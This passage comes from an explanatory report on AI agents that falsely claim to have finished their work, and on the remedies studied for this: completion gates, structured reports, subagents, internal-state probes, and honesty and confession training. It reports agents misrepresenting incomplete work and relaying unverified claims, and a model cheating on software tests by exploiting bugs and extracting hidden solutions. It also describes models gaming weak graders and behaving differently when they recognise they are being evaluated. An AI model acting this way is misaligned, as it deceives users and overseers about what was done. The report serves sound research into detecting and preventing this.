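The formula for false success messages gives a rough idea of what a gate could achieve. Suppose it stops a share $c$ of the failed runs that the agent would have declared successful, and passes all the successful ones. Then the share of "done" jobs that actually failed is

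$$\frac{fh(1-c)}{fh(1-c) + (1-f)s}.$$

With the tau2-bench values used earlier, a gate with $c = 0.8$ would cut this share from 7.0% to 1.5%.

Retries weaken the gate. If faulty work has a probability $q$ of passing the checks on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it passes at least once in $n$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. For $q = 5\%$, that probability is 14% for three attempts and 40% for ten, which is one reason to cap the number of attempts.

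An agent may also try to pass the gate without doing the job. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. An agent like this might edit a test or write code that handles only the tested cases.

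The danger grows if developers also use the gate's verdict as a training reward, because the model can learn such shortcuts and use them in later jobs. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates tool output learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from AI judges rose without any gain in accuracy.

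Operators can make a completion gate harder to game by hiding some of its checks from the agent. They can also fully inspect a random sample of jobs marked "done". If the share of faulty jobs in the sample rises while the gate's pass rate stays the same, agents may be learning to pass the gate without doing the work.

The case that completion gates improve reporting still rests largely on reasoning rather than measurement. Yang and colleagues leave to future work a related intervention in which software would check each report as the agent produces it and return any discrepancies before the agent continues. They want to know whether this changes what agents claim and do next, and how much interruption, delay and false alarm it causes.

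### Report formats and separate scores

The agent's own part of the report can follow a stricter format. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion or working behaviour name the artifact or version it concerns, the conditions the agent tested, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the "deployed and healthy" claim described earlier, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
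|---|---|
| Version | The commit that contains the fix |
| Conditions tested | None on this version; the health result is for an older commit |
| Evidence | The record of the push, and the older health result |
| Not yet checked | Whether the server has started the new build |

To fill in the second row correctly, the agent would have had to compare the two commits.

Yang and colleagues recommend the same structure for the progress notes that agents leave for later sessions. The notes should store established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately, so the next agent doesn't treat an unchecked claim as a fact.

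A format can't guarantee disclosure, because an agent can write "nothing" in the last row. The OverclaimBench agents had to explain how they scoped their reviews, yet most of their incomplete reviews misled the reader. The harness should therefore fill in any field it can. Leaving the agent room to mention problems still helps. In tests by Guo and colleagues, three models concealed fewer failures once they no longer had to answer in a fixed format.

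For evaluation and training, Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. An evaluator would compare overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports of the same work. All three should earn the same task score but different reporting scores.

In the tooltip case, the agent had updated six of seven places. Suppose a scorer deducts two points for each false statement, and a second scorer also gives one point for each supported statement. These point values are only an illustration:

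| Report | Task credit | Penalties only | Penalties and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven places have the tooltip | 6/7 | −2 | 4 |
| Six places have it, and the chart button doesn't | 6/7 | 0 | 7 |
| I can't confirm any of the changes | 6/7 | 0 | 0 |

With penalties alone, the agent scores just as well by withdrawing every claim as by reporting accurately. Adding credit for supported statements makes accurate reporting score higher. But with a two-point penalty, the overstated report still scores higher than the empty one, and the penalty would have to exceed six points to reverse that.

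Yang and colleagues haven't tested these proposals. It is still unknown whether the format would change readers' decisions, or whether feedback on individual claims would make reports more faithful without reducing how much work agents complete.

### Delegation to subagents

An agent that stops a long job early might finish more of it by handing parts to subagents. In the delegation experiment described earlier, Smyth and colleagues compared 600 file reviews in which agents were told to use subagents with 600 in which they were told not to. According to the logs, the agents followed the instruction in every run.

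Delegating to subagents improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%. The share of planted defects identified in the reports rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete with subagents, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. The overall share was higher than without subagents.

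That increase doesn't mean that delegation misled more readers overall, because it also left fewer reviews incomplete. Multiplying the published rates by the number of incomplete reviews gives these counts per 100 runs:

| Model | Incomplete, no subagents | Incomplete, with subagents | Misleading, no subagents | Misleading, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 57 | 45 | 48 |
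| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 6 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 22 | 37 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 | 22 | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 | 64 | 70 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 24 | 45 | 24 |

In total, misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 of 600, mostly because agents finished the job more often. But Sonnet 5 still left 57 reviews incomplete and misled the reader slightly more often than before.

The main agent may not know what its subagents missed. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." Before the report goes out, the harness could combine the main agent's and subagents' logs and add a list of files that no agent touched to the report.

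### Honesty prompts and monitoring internal states

Xu and colleagues compared changes to the prompt with MCAIR, their system for monitoring a model's internal activity. The agent framework they used came with a prompt that included an instruction not to give up. They tested this "pressure" prompt, a neutral version without the instruction, and an "honesty" version with instructions to report only what the agent could verify and to disclose any substitute source. If the agent reached its step limit, a longer version of the honesty instructions appeared before the final answer.

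MCAIR starts from the idea that a model's internal state may contain signs of a coming false report. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers. At each step $t$, MCAIR takes the list $h_t$ for the last token of the model's input, at one chosen layer. It then joins three such lists into one:

$$z_t = [\,h_1;\ \bar{h}_t;\ h_t\,].$$

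Here $h_1$ comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task, and $\bar{h}_t$ is an average over the previous two or three steps that gives later ones more weight. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads internal states, turns $z_t$ into an estimated risk of a false report:

$$\text{risk}_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z_t + b)}}.$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled runs. Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 such runs from three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it. On runs outside its training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best AI judge. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini, so the test doesn't show that a probe would beat a current model acting as the judge.

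When the risk exceeds 0.5 during a run, MCAIR interrupts the task and prompts the agent to audit whether its evidence supports its progress, whether a tool failed, and whether it needs to disclose another source. A run can have up to three interruptions, each with up to two audit steps. MCAIR checks the risk again before releasing the final report and can request up to two revisions.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on two of the three models. The table gives the share of judgeable runs with a false report of completion:

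| Model | Prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Pressure | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Honesty | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Pressure | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Honesty | 37.7% | 14.0% |

On average, MCAIR cut the rate from 56.9% to 16.3%, a relative reduction of about 71%. The 40.6% reduction that Xu and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points.

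The honesty prompt also worked and is far easier to adopt. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate by more than half compared with the pressure prompt, while deleting the instruction not to give up made little or no difference. Combining the honesty prompt with MCAIR gave the lowest rates for both models.

The audits during the run and the final audit both contributed to the correction. For Gemma, the average rate was 17.2% with MCAIR, 30.7% without the audits during the run, and 35.7% without the final audit. The comparisons didn't include an agent that audited itself on every run regardless of risk, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the probe rather than from the audits it triggered.

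The tasks also limit what the results show about ordinary use. Most were Guo and colleagues' obstructed tasks, so an audit that always led agents to admit failure would have scored well. On feasible tasks, the same audit might lead agents to report failure when they had succeeded, and the false-report rate wouldn't show this.

A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies using a proprietary model through an online service don't normally have. The usual alternative is to read the model's written reasoning, but this can miss false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes that it would disclose this. Its final response could still present unverified work as complete, and a monitor that read only the reasoning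 couldn't detect the false report.

This problem may get worse. OpenAI (2026) reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The company is investigating other methods, including monitors that read internal activity.

### Rewarding an honest admission

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on tasks they couldn't complete and rewarding them for admitting it, as Smyth and colleagues describe. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when the company removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning responses, according to a company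 statement quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*.

GPT-5 did better in both comparisons, but they can't isolate the effect of the training because the two models differ in many other ways. The larger improvement came on a test that was much like the training, with a plainly impossible task. Neither figure measures only false reports of completed actions.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it introduced this training. Smyth and colleagues found that, on OverclaimBench, the models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the reader in 93.6%.

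The training may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how otherwise identical models would have behaved without it, and they might have left more reviews incomplete or made more explicit false claims. The tasks also differ, since something prevented the model from succeeding in the training, whereas the OverclaimBench agents could have finished but stopped early. A model could learn to report a missing tool without learning to check how many files it had left unopened. Later training may also have weakened the original effect. But whatever honesty training these models received wasn't enough to make them disclose unfinished reviews.

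OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 gave mixed results. To forecast how a model will behave, the company takes real conversations and has the new model rewrite the last response. In simulated ChatGPT use, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. That estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many behaviours at once. In simulations of the company's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one real case, it updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when its script had just inserted the expected answer.

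GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that target false reports directly. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so the ratios don't describe ordinary use.

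The improvement has no single known cause. OpenAI changed Astra's alignment training at many stages, from the composition of the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. In the simulation of internal coding work, 9.6% of Astra's runs included reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence.

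A broken search tool is also easy to notice, and Astra may be less reliable when nothing signals a gap, as in the long document searches of MExAS.

Another OpenAI experiment came closer to isolating the effect of honesty training. *OpenAI Trains AI To Stay Honest, And The Effect Spreads Everywhere* describes how researchers mixed a small share of invented conversations into a larger training run to teach traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 benchmarks of deception, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended work) and harmful advice, the resulting model did better than models trained with the same computing power. Training only on health conversations also improved results in unrelated areas.

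However, better behaviour in conversation may not carry over to agents' work. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in coding tasks. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow addition to training can solve the problem of false reports if the rest of the process still rewards agents for appearing to finish. They emphasise what the grader can see, because a grader with access to the whole run can compare the report with the work, even if it gives only one score at the end.

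### Training models to confess

OpenAI's work on confessions adds a second report instead of trying to change the original one. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

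This separation removes the penalty for admitting misconduct. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI researchers compare it to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it earned from the misbehaviour. The drawback, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

On average across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If half the answers had broken an instruction, for example, 8.8% of violations would have gone unconfessed.

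OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit it, so its main answers scored better while their true accuracy fell. The confessions had an equally weak grader but became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all of the model's violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. The company describes the work as a small proof of concept, and its tests didn't focus on reports of completed actions.

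A confession could reveal a gap that an agent knowingly left out of its report, but it would be less useful if the agent had lost track of its work. OpenAI found that most missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. An agent that wrongly believes it has opened all twelve invoices has no reason to confess, but the harness can still list the three it never opened.
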